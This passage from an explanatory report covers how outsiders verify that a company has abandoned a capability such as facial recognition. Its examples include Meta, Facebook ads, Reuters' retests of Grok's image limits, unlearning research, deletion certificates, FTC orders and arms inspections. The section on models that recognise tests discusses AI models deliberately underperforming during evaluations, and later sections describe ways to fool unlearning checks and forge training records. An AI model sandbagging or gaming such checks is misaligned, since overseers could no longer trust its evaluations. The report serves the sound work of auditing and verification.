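The removal proved only that the new version of the app lacked the feature. Meta almost certainly kept its own copies and could put the code back in another update, so its recovery time may be only days. It would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring NameTag back, or what it had done with any data from internal tests. About a month later its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in an interview that Meta was exploring a feature to help wearers recognise people they had already met, which blind users in particular had asked for. Social Media Today, which reported the interview, accused Meta of an untrue denial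 in June, which seems too harsh because Meta's statement that month did say it was exploring such features. Still, the interview showed that an outsider would have been wrong to take the feature's removal as proof that the project was over.

The app's code also could not show where the face-matching model came from, because a model's weights do not include a list of the pictures used to train it. A press release from the law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026) announces a lawsuit, filed on 4 September, which alleges that Meta used Facebook and Instagram pictures to develop facial recognition without consent. If the case goes far enough, a court could order Meta to hand over internal records, which would be better evidence than anything in the app.

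The first parts of NameTag sat in a very widely used app for about five months before WIRED reported them, which suggests that outsiders can take months to notice such code. A verifier can notice it sooner by saving every version of the installer and comparing each with the one before, since a new face-matching model is much easier to spot as an addition than among thousands of old files. Saved installers also stop the company from later disputing what an earlier version contained.

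Comparing doesn't help if the code never leaves the company. Larkfield's cameras might only send video to Larkfield's servers and receive an alert in return. The software in the shop would then look the same whether those servers matched faces or counted customers, so finding no face-matching code in it would be almost no evidence that Larkfield had stopped.

### Repeating the old use

A verifier who cannot see the servers can still try to do what the company says is no longer possible. The news organisation ProPublica tried this on Facebook's advertising system. In 2016 it bought a housing advertisement and used Facebook's menus to hide the advertisement from people with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. US law forbids housing advertisements that discriminate by race. In February 2017 Facebook said it would no longer approve advertisements for housing,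 jobs or credit that targeted racial categories. Advertisers in those fields who chose their audience in other ways would have to certify that they were obeying the law.

That November ProPublica bought the same advertisement again, for a fictional apartment, with the same exclusions. The only change it could find in the system was that Facebook had renamed "Ethnic Affinity" as "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it to a different menu. The reporters then bought dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one and never asked for a certification. Each approval took three minutes or less, except for one advertisement that excluded people interested in Islam, which took 22 minutes.

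Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. If Facebook's system had caught one such advertisement in five, and had judged each one independently, the chance of two dozen getting through would be about 0.5%, though its judgments were probably not independent. Facebook blamed a "technical failure" and said that the system had flagged millions of other advertisements, and both statements may be true. ProPublica showed that the promised check did not work on its rental advertisements that week, but could not show whether the check had ever worked or how hard Facebook had tried to make it work.

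ProPublica also had to defend its method, because its rules normally forbid reporters to impersonate anyone. It argued that it had no other way to test Facebook's promise, and it cancelled each advertisement as soon as Facebook accepted it so that hardly anyone would see it. Facebook apologised and again promised to do better, and that promise needed testing too. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance sued Facebook, alleging that landlords could still exclude families with children, women and other protected groups (ProPublica, 2018).

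Someone could test Larkfield in much the same way. A volunteer whose face is on a shop's watch list would walk past the camera while a colleague checked whether the staff received an alert. The volunteer would also have to do this before the promised stop, because otherwise the lack of an alert afterwards might mean only that the camera was badly placed or that the volunteer had never been on the list.

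#### Watching what ordinary users receive

While ProPublica's reporters posed as advertisers, The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, collected what Facebook showed to real people. Facebook had promised to stop recommending political groups ahead of the US elections (Sonnemaker, 2021, *Facebook says it won't promote political groups in the 'long term'*). The Markup (2021) tracked Facebook's recommendations to a nationwide panel of more than 1,900 users. In December 2020, 12 of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most to the panel were political. Facebook kept recommending political groups in January, even after it said in a blog post on 11 January that it was not doing so.

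Facebook renewed the promise in late January, this time for the "long term". In its follow-up, The Markup (2021) found only one political group in the top 100 between 1 February and 1 June, judging by the groups' names, descriptions, rules and posts. The fall from 12 to one is fairly good evidence that Facebook had changed something, and nobody could have measured that fall without the earlier count. But Facebook had also shown the panel recommendations for 15 groups with names like "Joe Biden Is Not My President", nearly all of them outside the top 100.

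The size of the panel limits what it can detect. If Facebook shows a recommendation to one user in 1,000, chosen at random, a panel of 1,900 has about an 85% chance of including at least one person who sees it. If Facebook shows it to one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 17%. A company could therefore continue a renounced practice on a small scale, or in a country where the panel has no members, with little risk that the panel would detect it.

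That October, The Markup (2021) reported on leaked documents showing that Facebook had investigated the recommendations itself and found the same problems The Markup had found in January. Such confirmation is unusual because most verifiers never find out whether the company privately agreed with them.

#### Grok's image editing

A retest may also find that a company has blocked one way of using a capability but not another. In January 2026 the social network X announced that it had stopped its chatbot, Grok, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026), nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second later that month. Grok's public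 account on X was producing fewer such images, but the chatbot still made them when users asked it directly.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence that the limits had become stricter. The requests that still succeeded are very strong evidence that the limits were incomplete. A company can always say it has since fixed the problem, and the only way to check is to send a similar set of requests again.

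### Blocked products and missing abilities

Even if Grok had refused all 98 requests, Reuters would not have known whether the model had lost the ability to make the pictures or something was stopping it. Companies often add a filter to a product, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers without changing the model. They can also train the model itself to refuse. Either way, the model may still have the capability, and the company's engineers can remove the filter at any time.

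A working filter is enough if the company promised only that customers would not be able to use the capability. If the company said that it no longer had the capability, a verifier needs access to the model without its filters, and preferably to the weights, to test that claim.

A facial recognition system that names people needs a model that turns faces into numbers and a database that links those numbers to names. If Larkfield empties the database, the product will fail to name anyone in a test, even though the model works as well as before. An auditor should therefore bring a small database of volunteers' faces and names and check whether the model can match new photographs to it. The researcher who added a face to Meta's app did something similar, and a feature that had looked dormant started to work.

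### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

Elicitation means trying to bring out an ability that a model may have. Suppose a developer claims that its general-purpose model cannot tell whether two photographs show the same person. A tester might begin by asking it to compare two faces. If it refuses or guesses, the tester could rephrase the question, show it solved examples, let it use a program that enlarges parts of a picture, or take many answers and keep the most common one. With access to the weights, the tester could also fine-tune the model on a few hundred labelled pairs.

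Success at any of these steps refutes the developer's claim, but failure at all of them does not prove it, because a better method might have worked. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of a model's answers can establish only a lower bound on how badly it could behave. A capability score is also a lower bound. If a model scores 10%, someone with better prompts or tools might get 60% from the same weights a year later.

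Access to the weights improves the estimate. Che and colleagues tried to restore harmful abilities in language models that had been treated to remove them. Five of their methods changed only the input, and six changed the weights or the signals inside the model. The results of the second group predicted how well untried input methods would work, and tended to overestimate their success rather than underestimate it. A verifier who is allowed to alter the weights can therefore learn something about how well untried prompts would work.

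A test that doesn't find the renounced ability is hard to interpret unless the testers' detection probability is known. One way to estimate it is for a third party to take several models that have the ability, suppress it by different methods, and mix them with models that never had it for the testers to practice on. If the testers find the ability in eight of ten suppressed models, their detection probability is perhaps 80%, and finding nothing in the company's model would lower an initial 30% chance that the ability remains to about 8%. If they find it in three of ten, the chance would fall from 30% to only about 23%. These estimates assume that the company hides abilities no better than the third party does.

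#### Models that recognise tests

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. That assumption has failed for other products. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and fully run the pollution controls only during the test. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

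AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how well models could classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given a random example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Newer models may well have closed that gap.

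If a model can recognise a test, a verifier cannot rule out that a low score reflects deliberate underperformance, although the model may still have done its best. The company may have trained it to underperform, or it may have learned to do so some other way. The verifier should therefore lower its estimate of the probability that the test would detect the capability, as it should for any search that might be looking for the wrong sign.

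Verifiers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or compare test answers with records of real use. They can also fine-tune the model on correct answers, which tends to make it harder for the model to keep deliberately underperforming. None of these methods gives verifiers as much confidence in the results as they would have if the model had performed at its full ability.

### Abilities that return after unlearning

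A company might answer these doubts by removing the ability from a finished model through unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain data or learned certain skills. An unlearned model can fail every ordinary test of the ability and still regain it with further training, so researchers check how much training that takes.

Very little fine-tuning is enough to undo most unlearning methods. Che and colleagues undid the best methods they tested within 16 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after the model has processed a small batch of examples, and 16 steps may take only minutes. A company that relied on such a method could pass an audit and restore the capability within hours.

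The extra training in these results may have uncovered something that was still in the weights, or it may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then asked about other lost facts that nobody could work out from the first group. On these, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining had not supplied those facts, most of them must still have been in the weights.

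Skills are harder to separate in this way, because a model trained on one set of faces learns something about all faces. A verifier could instead compare the suspect model with a similar one that never had the ability. If the suspect model matches faces well after 50 examples and the other model needs 50,000, the suspect model almost certainly kept most of the skill.

A model can behave as if it lacks an ability and still retain it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues took a model with an unwanted ability and trained it to imitate one that had never learned the unwanted material. The trained model behaved as if the ability were gone, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought it back. The ability returned much more slowly when they trained a new model, with random starting weights, on the unlearned model's answers, because the new model learned the behaviour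 without the hidden ability. They also tested a version that partly scrambles the old weights instead of replacing them all. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation. These experiments used simple language and arithmetic tasks, so the reduction in computation may not carry over to a large commercial model.

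Another approach is to plan for removal during the original training. For *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned about a chosen subject to a separate set of its weights, which they could then delete. In one experiment, they trained a model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology this way. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common unlearning method. That is an improvement, but the number of steps is still small enough that a company with its own chips could restore the knowledge with little compute.

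The strongest results come from never training the model on the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models held up well against up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. By the researchers' measure, they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

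A renunciation backed by filtered training data therefore deserves more credit than one backed by unlearning, and much more than one backed by a filter on the product. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because they would need evidence of what went into the training run. A model that resists 10,000 steps of training may still regain the capability with more. A developer that still has the removed data can also put it back and train again, since it has already shown it can afford to.

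Outside information or tools can give a model an ability it lacks. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Larkfield could likewise show an auditor an assistant that has never learned to match faces, then connect it to another company's face-matching service the next day.

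## Confirming that data and models were deleted

A company that has destroyed its data and models needs longer to restart than one that has only switched a product off. But outsiders seldom watch the destruction, so they usually have to decide how much to trust a deletion certificate, a signed statement that the data or models are gone. Facebook accepted several such statements about data held by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and reporters later found that some of the data still existed.

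### Cambridge Analytica's certificates

The data came from a personality quiz that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, ran on Facebook. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the quiz had collected the profiles of at least 250,000 people who took it and at least 50 million of their friends. Those who took the quiz had been falsely told that it collected nothing that could identify them.

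Facebook asked Cambridge Analytica in December 2015 to erase what it had derived from the data. The news article *Social network failed to make firm delete valuable models derived from data* (2018) gives Facebook's account of the replies. In January 2016 the firm emailed that it had deleted the data and that its server held no backups. In September its lawyers added that it had also deleted the derivative data. Facebook did not receive a formal certificate until April 2017, five months after the US presidential election, in which the firm had worked for Donald Trump's campaign.

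Engadget (2018) asked why the firm needed until April to certify a deletion that its lawyers had described as finished in September. The certificate may only have formalized an earlier deletion, but Facebook couldn't know because it hadn't checked whether the firm had erased the derived material.

The certificates were also limited in scope. Business Insider describes those signed by Kogan, by the firm's chief executive Alexander Nix and by Christopher Wylie, a former employee who became a whistleblower. The signatories declared that they had destroyed the data in storage "under my direct or influential control". Someone could sign that honestly while a former colleague kept a copy on a laptop. Nix's certificate is undated, so a reader cannot tell which period it covers.

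According to *Cambridge Analytica and Facebook*, The New York Times' guide to its coverage, reporters found in March 2018 that some of the raw data still existed beyond Facebook's control, despite the certificates. Channel 4 News, a British programme, obtained a cache of data from a Cambridge Analytica source. The firm still maintained that an audit would confirm the deletion, as reported in KSL TV's *Cambridge Analytica claims audit will confirm it deleted Facebook data* (2018). The cache shows that Facebook was wrong to treat the certificates as conclusive, though it doesn't prove that Nix lied, because the source may have kept it without the firm's knowledge.

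Facebook then tried to audit the deletion, more than two years after asking for it. *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (Facebook, 2018) announced that the company had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, and that Cambridge Analytica had agreed to give complete access to its servers. Kogan had agreed verbally to an audit and Wylie had declined. The audit had barely begun when British authorities ordered the auditors out of Cambridge Analytica's offices, according to *Facebook Sent Auditors to Ensure Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Hiding User Data* (Meyer, 2018). The UK's data protection regulator wanted to search the offices itself, and its investigators eventually had 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data to examine.

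A certificate of deletion is weak evidence because a company that kept the data has almost as much reason to sign as one that deleted it. Suppose 95% of companies that had deleted their data would sign, and so would 80% of those that had kept it. A signature would lower the probability that a company kept its data from 30% to only about 27%. A refusal would raise it to about 63%, so asking for a certificate is still worthwhile.

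### Listing what has to go

If Larkfield promised to destroy its face-matching system, it would have to delete shoppers' photographs, the faceprints computed from them, and the labels recording which pictures show the same person. It would also have to delete the finished weights and probably several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that engineers save during training in case the computer crashes. There may also be versions fine-tuned for particular customers, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original. Backups would hold older versions of all this, and contractors, customers and former employees may have their own copies.

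Deleting some of the data or models may hardly affect the capability. Meta's 2021 promise, for example, covered only faceprints, and Larkfield could delete all its photographs and still recognise new faces if it kept the model's weights.

A company can restart development from a single surviving copy of the weights. If Larkfield has ten copies and a 95% chance of finding and erasing each one, independently of the others, the chance that it erases all ten is only about 60%. Larkfield could therefore make an honest and fairly careful effort and sign a certificate in good faith while a copy still exists.

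The verifier should see the list of data and models to be deleted before deletion starts, because deletion also destroys the evidence of what existed. An empty folder doesn't show whether the company left a second folder off the list. Before deletion, the verifier can compare the list with other records, such as backup schedules, cloud storage bills and the training code, which specifies the files it reads and writes. If Larkfield says it has deleted 40 terabytes from a cloud service, its next bill should fall by about the cost of storing that much data.

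The auditor can also compute a hash of each listed file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. Searching Larkfield's other machines for the same hashes would find renamed or moved copies. But it would miss compressed or encrypted copies, or a model saved with slightly rounded weights, so finding no matches is much better evidence against forgotten copies than against hidden ones.

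### FTC orders to destroy models

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. This remedy, called "algorithmic disgorgement," makes a company give up models that it built with improperly obtained data. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had closed by then. Later orders against three operating companies are more useful examples of verification.

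| | Everalbum (2021) | WW and Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Photo storage app | Weight management app for children | Pharmacy chain |
| Deadline for data | 30 days for departed users' photos, 90 days for faceprints | 30 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for models | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| What the FTC receives | Sworn statements on photos, faceprints and models | A written statement on the data and a sworn one on the models | A sworn statement covering images and models |

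According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had already broken one deletion promise. The company told users it would delete their photographs when they closed their accounts, the FTC said, but kept them indefinitely. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying this. The FTC also made the company delete its models, a decision that Rohit Chopra, one of the agency's commissioners, called a "course correction".

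The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its app, Ever. This probably covers even a model trained mostly on other pictures. For each deletion, the company had to send a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, though the order does not specify which officer must sign. Everalbum could keep material that another law or a court required it to keep, but it had to describe what it kept and why, and swear to the deletion within 30 days after that requirement ended.

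The FTC also gave itself ways to check. Everalbum had to submit a detailed compliance report after a year. For the 20 years that the order normally lasts, FTC staff may demand records with ten days' notice, interview anyone at the company who agrees, and pose as customers. These powers are considerable, but the FTC has to decide to use them. The order does not require an outside auditor, an inventory of the models before they are destroyed, or that Everalbum ask its customers to delete copies. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that the order became final after a public consultation that produced only three publicly available comments.

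Everalbum's facial recognition business, Paravision, continued after the FTC's order. It told reporters in January 2021 that it had launched a new model the previous September without using Ever users' data. If so, the company could destroy every model the order covered and still sell facial recognition. The FTC wanted to deprive Everalbum of what it had gained from the photographs and did not ask it to give up the technology, so the order was not proof that Everalbum had renounced facial recognition.

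Compliance with the order against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo was easier to test. The companies had collected children's data without proper parental consent, and a court approved the settlement on 3 March (FTC, 2022). They had 30 days to delete the data (Millar and Marshall) and 90 days to delete the models and confirm the deletion under oath (quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*, 2022). They also had to say how they had notified parents and how many accounts had received the notice (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). An investigator can compare that number with the accounts in the companies' earlier records, which would be impossible if the companies had only stated that they had deleted everything.

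#### Copies held by others

Rite Aid had used facial recognition in its shops, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it from doing so for five years. The order also gave Rite Aid 60 days to identify every third party that had received the images or anything derived from them, tell each one to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid then had to send the FTC its instructions and all the replies. An FTC investigator could therefore contact any third party that had not replied, which would be impossible if Rite Aid had only sworn that it had told everyone.

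This arrangement still has gaps. Rite Aid draws up the list of recipients, so the FTC would not learn of any that Rite Aid left out. The order also exempts government bodies, so Rite Aid did not have to tell police forces to delete the images they had from its cameras. The suppliers' confirmations are themselves deletion certificates and, unlike Rite Aid's, are not given under oath.

The order requires an outside assessor to examine Rite Aid's information security programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The FTC can reject the company's choice of assessor. The assessor must state the evidence examined and the hours worked, and may not rely primarily on what managers say. But the assessor's job is to judge the security programme, including Rite Aid's policies on deleting data, and an assessor could find those policies excellent without checking whether the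 company had deleted the face models.

### How good outside assessments have been

The FTC had reason to forbid assessors from relying on managers' word. A 2012 order required Facebook to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017, during which Facebook learned about Cambridge Analytica, and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working with sufficient effectiveness.

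PwC may have done just what the order asked. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor, argued in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016) that such assessments are much weaker than audits. An auditor tests a company against an outside standard, while an assessor can largely test whether the company does what its own managers have described. A programme can therefore match that description and still miss a contractor with tens of millions of profiles. Megan Gray, a lawyer, made a similar criticism in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), after reading assessments whose conclusions rested heavily on the company's own assertions.

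Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC set stricter terms, requiring a new assessor to gather facts independently, take samples and run tests. In 2023 the FTC said this assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which had passed under the looser terms. The two results are not directly comparable, because the programme had changed since 2017, and Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt.

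Rite Aid's history also suggests some caution about relying on independent assessments. The company was already under a 2010 FTC order that required a security programme and outside checks on it. The FTC alleged in a 2023 complaint that Rite Aid had failed to implement or maintain that programme. In its press release, the FTC also alleged that the company had carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no documents to back them up. When a company is described as "subject to independent assessments", it therefore helps to know what the assessor had to test and whether that included deletion.

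### The Anthropic authors' settlement

Courts and private parties have continued to rely on written assurances. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the iris-scanning project Worldcoin to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days, under the supervision of the country's data protection commissioner. The largest recent settlement, between the AI company Anthropic and a group of authors, doesn't put an official in charge of supervising deletion.

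The authors sued because Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the original downloaded files and any copies made from them. Anthropic has 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files and send written certification to the authors' lawyers. The agreement does not require an oath or an outside audit. Like the Everalbum order, it exempts files that the company has a legal duty to preserve.

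A judge entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), so the deadline fell on 19 August. The certificate goes to the lawyers, and the agreement does not require anyone to publish it, so an author who wants to know whether the files are gone would have to ask the lawyers.

Verifying deletion can also depend on where a file came from. Anthropic had scanned printed books, and the agreement lets it keep those scans and all copies made from them. It may therefore have to delete one copy of a novel but be allowed to keep another with the same text. An inspector who found the novel on Anthropic's servers could not establish a violation without evidence that the file came from the pirated download, such as download logs or records of when and how each copy was made.

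The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete its models. One author asked for the models to be deleted, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) overruled the objection because the request went beyond the settlement. The order quotes Anthropic's statement that no part of either collection of pirated files was in the training data of any of its "commercially released" language models. If that is true, deleting those models would not have removed anything that came from the pirated files. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released.

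The authors' lawyers were better placed to judge this than the public. Piracy Monitor's *Authors win piracy case against Anthropic AI* quotes them as saying they took or defended 20 depositions, reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages and inspected at least three terabytes of training data. That makes the representation more credible than an untested one, although nobody outside the case can tell what share of the training data they saw. The court has kept the power to enforce the agreement, so Anthropic could end up back before the judge if anyone discovered that its certificate was false.

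### Clearview AI and regulators abroad

The FTC can demand records from an American company, and a California judge can summon one to court, but a regulator in another country may be unable to do either. Clearview AI, a US company, built a face search engine from billions of photos it copied from websites. Regulators in several countries ordered it to delete the photos of their residents.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Clearview to delete French residents' data in 2021 and got no satisfactory response. In October 2022 it fined Clearview €20 million, repeated the order, and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay after two months. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, so in April 2023 the CNIL concluded that it had not complied and added €5.2 million. The regulator had no access to the servers, so it made the company responsible for proving the deletion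 and treated silence as a failure to comply. That seems fair for deciding on a fine, but it didn't establish whether French residents' faces were still in the database.

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that compliance was impossible because nobody can tell from an online picture whether a person is French. The argument has some merit, since a company must find French faces before it can delete them. But pictures can be roughly sorted by place. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, Clearview agreed to keep trying to filter out pictures taken in or uploaded from that state.

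A company that keeps copying pictures from the web also has to stop new pictures of a person from replacing those it deleted. To recognise and reject them, it needs to keep that person's faceprint. A person's requests to have everything deleted and never to be added again may therefore conflict, and a verifier who finds a faceprint would have to work out what the company uses it for.

The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, warned Dutch organisations that using the service was illegal, and said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Australia's regulator ordered Clearview in 2021 to destroy images and faceprints collected in the country. In August 2024 the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that further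 action was not warranted, but did not announce that Clearview had destroyed anything. A regulator may close a case because it has run out of useful options, so a closed case is poor evidence of deletion.

### Testing whether a model learned from deleted data

A verifier who can't search a company's storage may still be able to test its models. A method called membership inference tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular item, such as one photograph. Models tend to do slightly better on examples they were trained on, so the tester gives the model the photograph, records how confident or accurate its answer is, and compares the score with scores for similar photographs that were certainly not in the training data.

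*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes a more careful version. The tester trains many models of the same kind, some with the photograph and some without it, then checks which group's scores the suspect model's score fits better. Carlini and colleagues argue that such a test should be judged by how many training photographs it identifies while wrongly flagging very few others. A test that is right 60% of the time on average may be useless if its result is never reliable for any one photograph.

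Suppose a test flags 20% of the photographs that a model trained on and 1% of those it did not. If a verifier initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Larkfield's model trained on a certain photograph, a flag raises that to about 90%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 26%. Testing many photographs provides stronger evidence. If the model trained on a whole set of photographs that Larkfield claims to have removed, the verifier could expect about ten flags among 50 of them. If it trained on none of them, there would probably be one flag or none.

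Large language models are harder to test because they are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it seen only once or a few times. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several methods on models whose training data is public, and found that in most settings they did barely better than guessing. Some methods appeared to succeed because the "unseen" examples were newer than the training data, which let the tests separate the two groups by date and topic without detecting any memory of the text.

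Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that a tester cannot fairly accuse a company without knowing how often the test would flag a model that was not trained on the item. Testers seldom have such a model, so they can only guess this rate.

One solution is for an author to generate 1,000 random strings of characters, choose one at random and hide it in a web page. If a model wasn't trained on that page, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it will assign the hidden string a higher probability than all the others. The author can run this test without knowing how the company trained the model. But the author has to plant the string before the company collects its data, and a model trained on it only once may not memorize it, so a negative result doesn't show that the company left the page out.

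Membership inference also can't distinguish between two copies of the same text. A test could show that an Anthropic model had learned from a certain novel, but not whether the company had used the pirated file or its own scan. Such tests examine only the model that the company presents, so they can't detect old weights on a backup drive or photographs that the company still stores but no longer uses.

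A company that expects tests for deletion can prepare for them. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model's owner could pass common checks while keeping what the model had learned from the supposedly deleted data.

### Why weights alone cannot prove unlearning

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that even full access to the weights would not show whether a model had unlearned particular data. The argument relies on the fact that, at each training step, the computer calculates a change to the weights for every example in the batch and applies the average.

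Imagine that a shopper called Ana wants Larkfield to remove her photograph from its model. For each training batch that included her photograph, Larkfield finds another batch, made up only of other people's photographs, that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. It then writes a training record with the substitute batches. Ana's photograph isn't in the record, but anyone who followed it would arrive at nearly the same weights. Larkfield could then claim that training without Ana's photograph could have produced its model, so there is nothing to remove.

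A company may be able to get the same model weights from training data that includes a person's records and from data that leaves them out. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and showed that it could work on small image classifiers. Where forging is possible, nobody can tell from the weights which data the company used. The researchers conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the steps a company carried out, and that a verifier must audit those steps.

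In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) dispute how easy forging is. They worked out conditions under which no other batch from the data could produce exactly the same change to the weights. The conditions held at every point in training that they sampled, including points where forging would have counted as possible under the earlier method. The results differ mainly because Thudi and colleagues allowed a small error at each step. Baluta and colleagues found that such errors grow as training continues, so the final models are noticeably different.

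This matters in practice because AI chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an auditor who repeats an honest company's training may not get exactly the same weights. The auditor has to tolerate some difference, and a company can try to hide a forgery within that margin. A forged record is less convincing when the auditor can demand a closer match. Forging a record that leaves out a million photographs would probably also be much harder than forging one that leaves out only Ana's, since the company would need enough other pictures to replace them all.

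But even if forging were impossible, Baluta and colleagues' check would still require the weights from particular points in training and the data used at those points. An auditor with only the finished weights has neither, so Larkfield would need to have kept reliable records made during training and to let the auditor see them.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Storage devices can give more definite proof of deletion. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes how a device can show that it has overwritten its memory. The verifier sends as much random data as the memory can hold, then a key that the device must use to compute a checksum of all the data. Because the key arrives last and random data can't be compressed, the device can give the right answer only by filling its whole memory, overwriting whatever was there before.

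Filling a large drive with random data is slow but feasible. At 250 megabytes a second, 20 terabytes takes about 22 hours. The verifier must also cut the drive off from other machines, because otherwise the company could store some of the random data on them and fetch it when needed.

The proof depends on knowing the drive's true capacity. A face-matching model of 200 megabytes would fit into 0.001% of a 20-terabyte drive, so a company could keep it in a tiny reserve that the verifier doesn't know about. Solid-state drives have such reserves because they set aside spare memory to replace worn-out parts. A verifier also can't rely on a drive's own erase command. When Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested several drives for *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), one reported a successful erasure while all of its data remained intact. Physically shredding a drive avoids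 both problems, if the verifier can watch and the company can do without the hardware.

Even a flawless proof that a drive was erased doesn't show whether other drives hold copies. Larkfield could copy its weights to a memory stick the day before it erases the drive.

Encryption can reduce the number of things that Larkfield has to destroy. If it had kept its weights encrypted from the start, with the key in a single secure device, destroying that key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups and copies held by contractors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts this method, called cryptographic erase, in its guidelines for wiping storage media. A verifier could watch the destruction of one small device instead of searching for ten copies. But Larkfield would still have had to decrypt the weights whenever it used the model, and anyone who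 saved them then would have a copy that works without the key.

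## How arms inspectors check that a weapons programme has ended

Since the early 1990s, international inspectors have checked several countries' claims to have given up nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Inspectors usually have a treaty that gives them access and a material they can weigh or sample, both of which people checking a company lack. Even so, they have sometimes doubted a state that had ended its programme, or failed to detect a programme that was continuing.

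### The inspection cycle

An inspection begins with a declaration. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, has 30 days to list its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the places that store them. Inspectors then make a baseline visit, where they count what is there, compare the buildings with the plans, take samples and seal containers so that a later team can tell whether anyone has opened them.

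Next they reconcile the records with the material. For a nuclear plant, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

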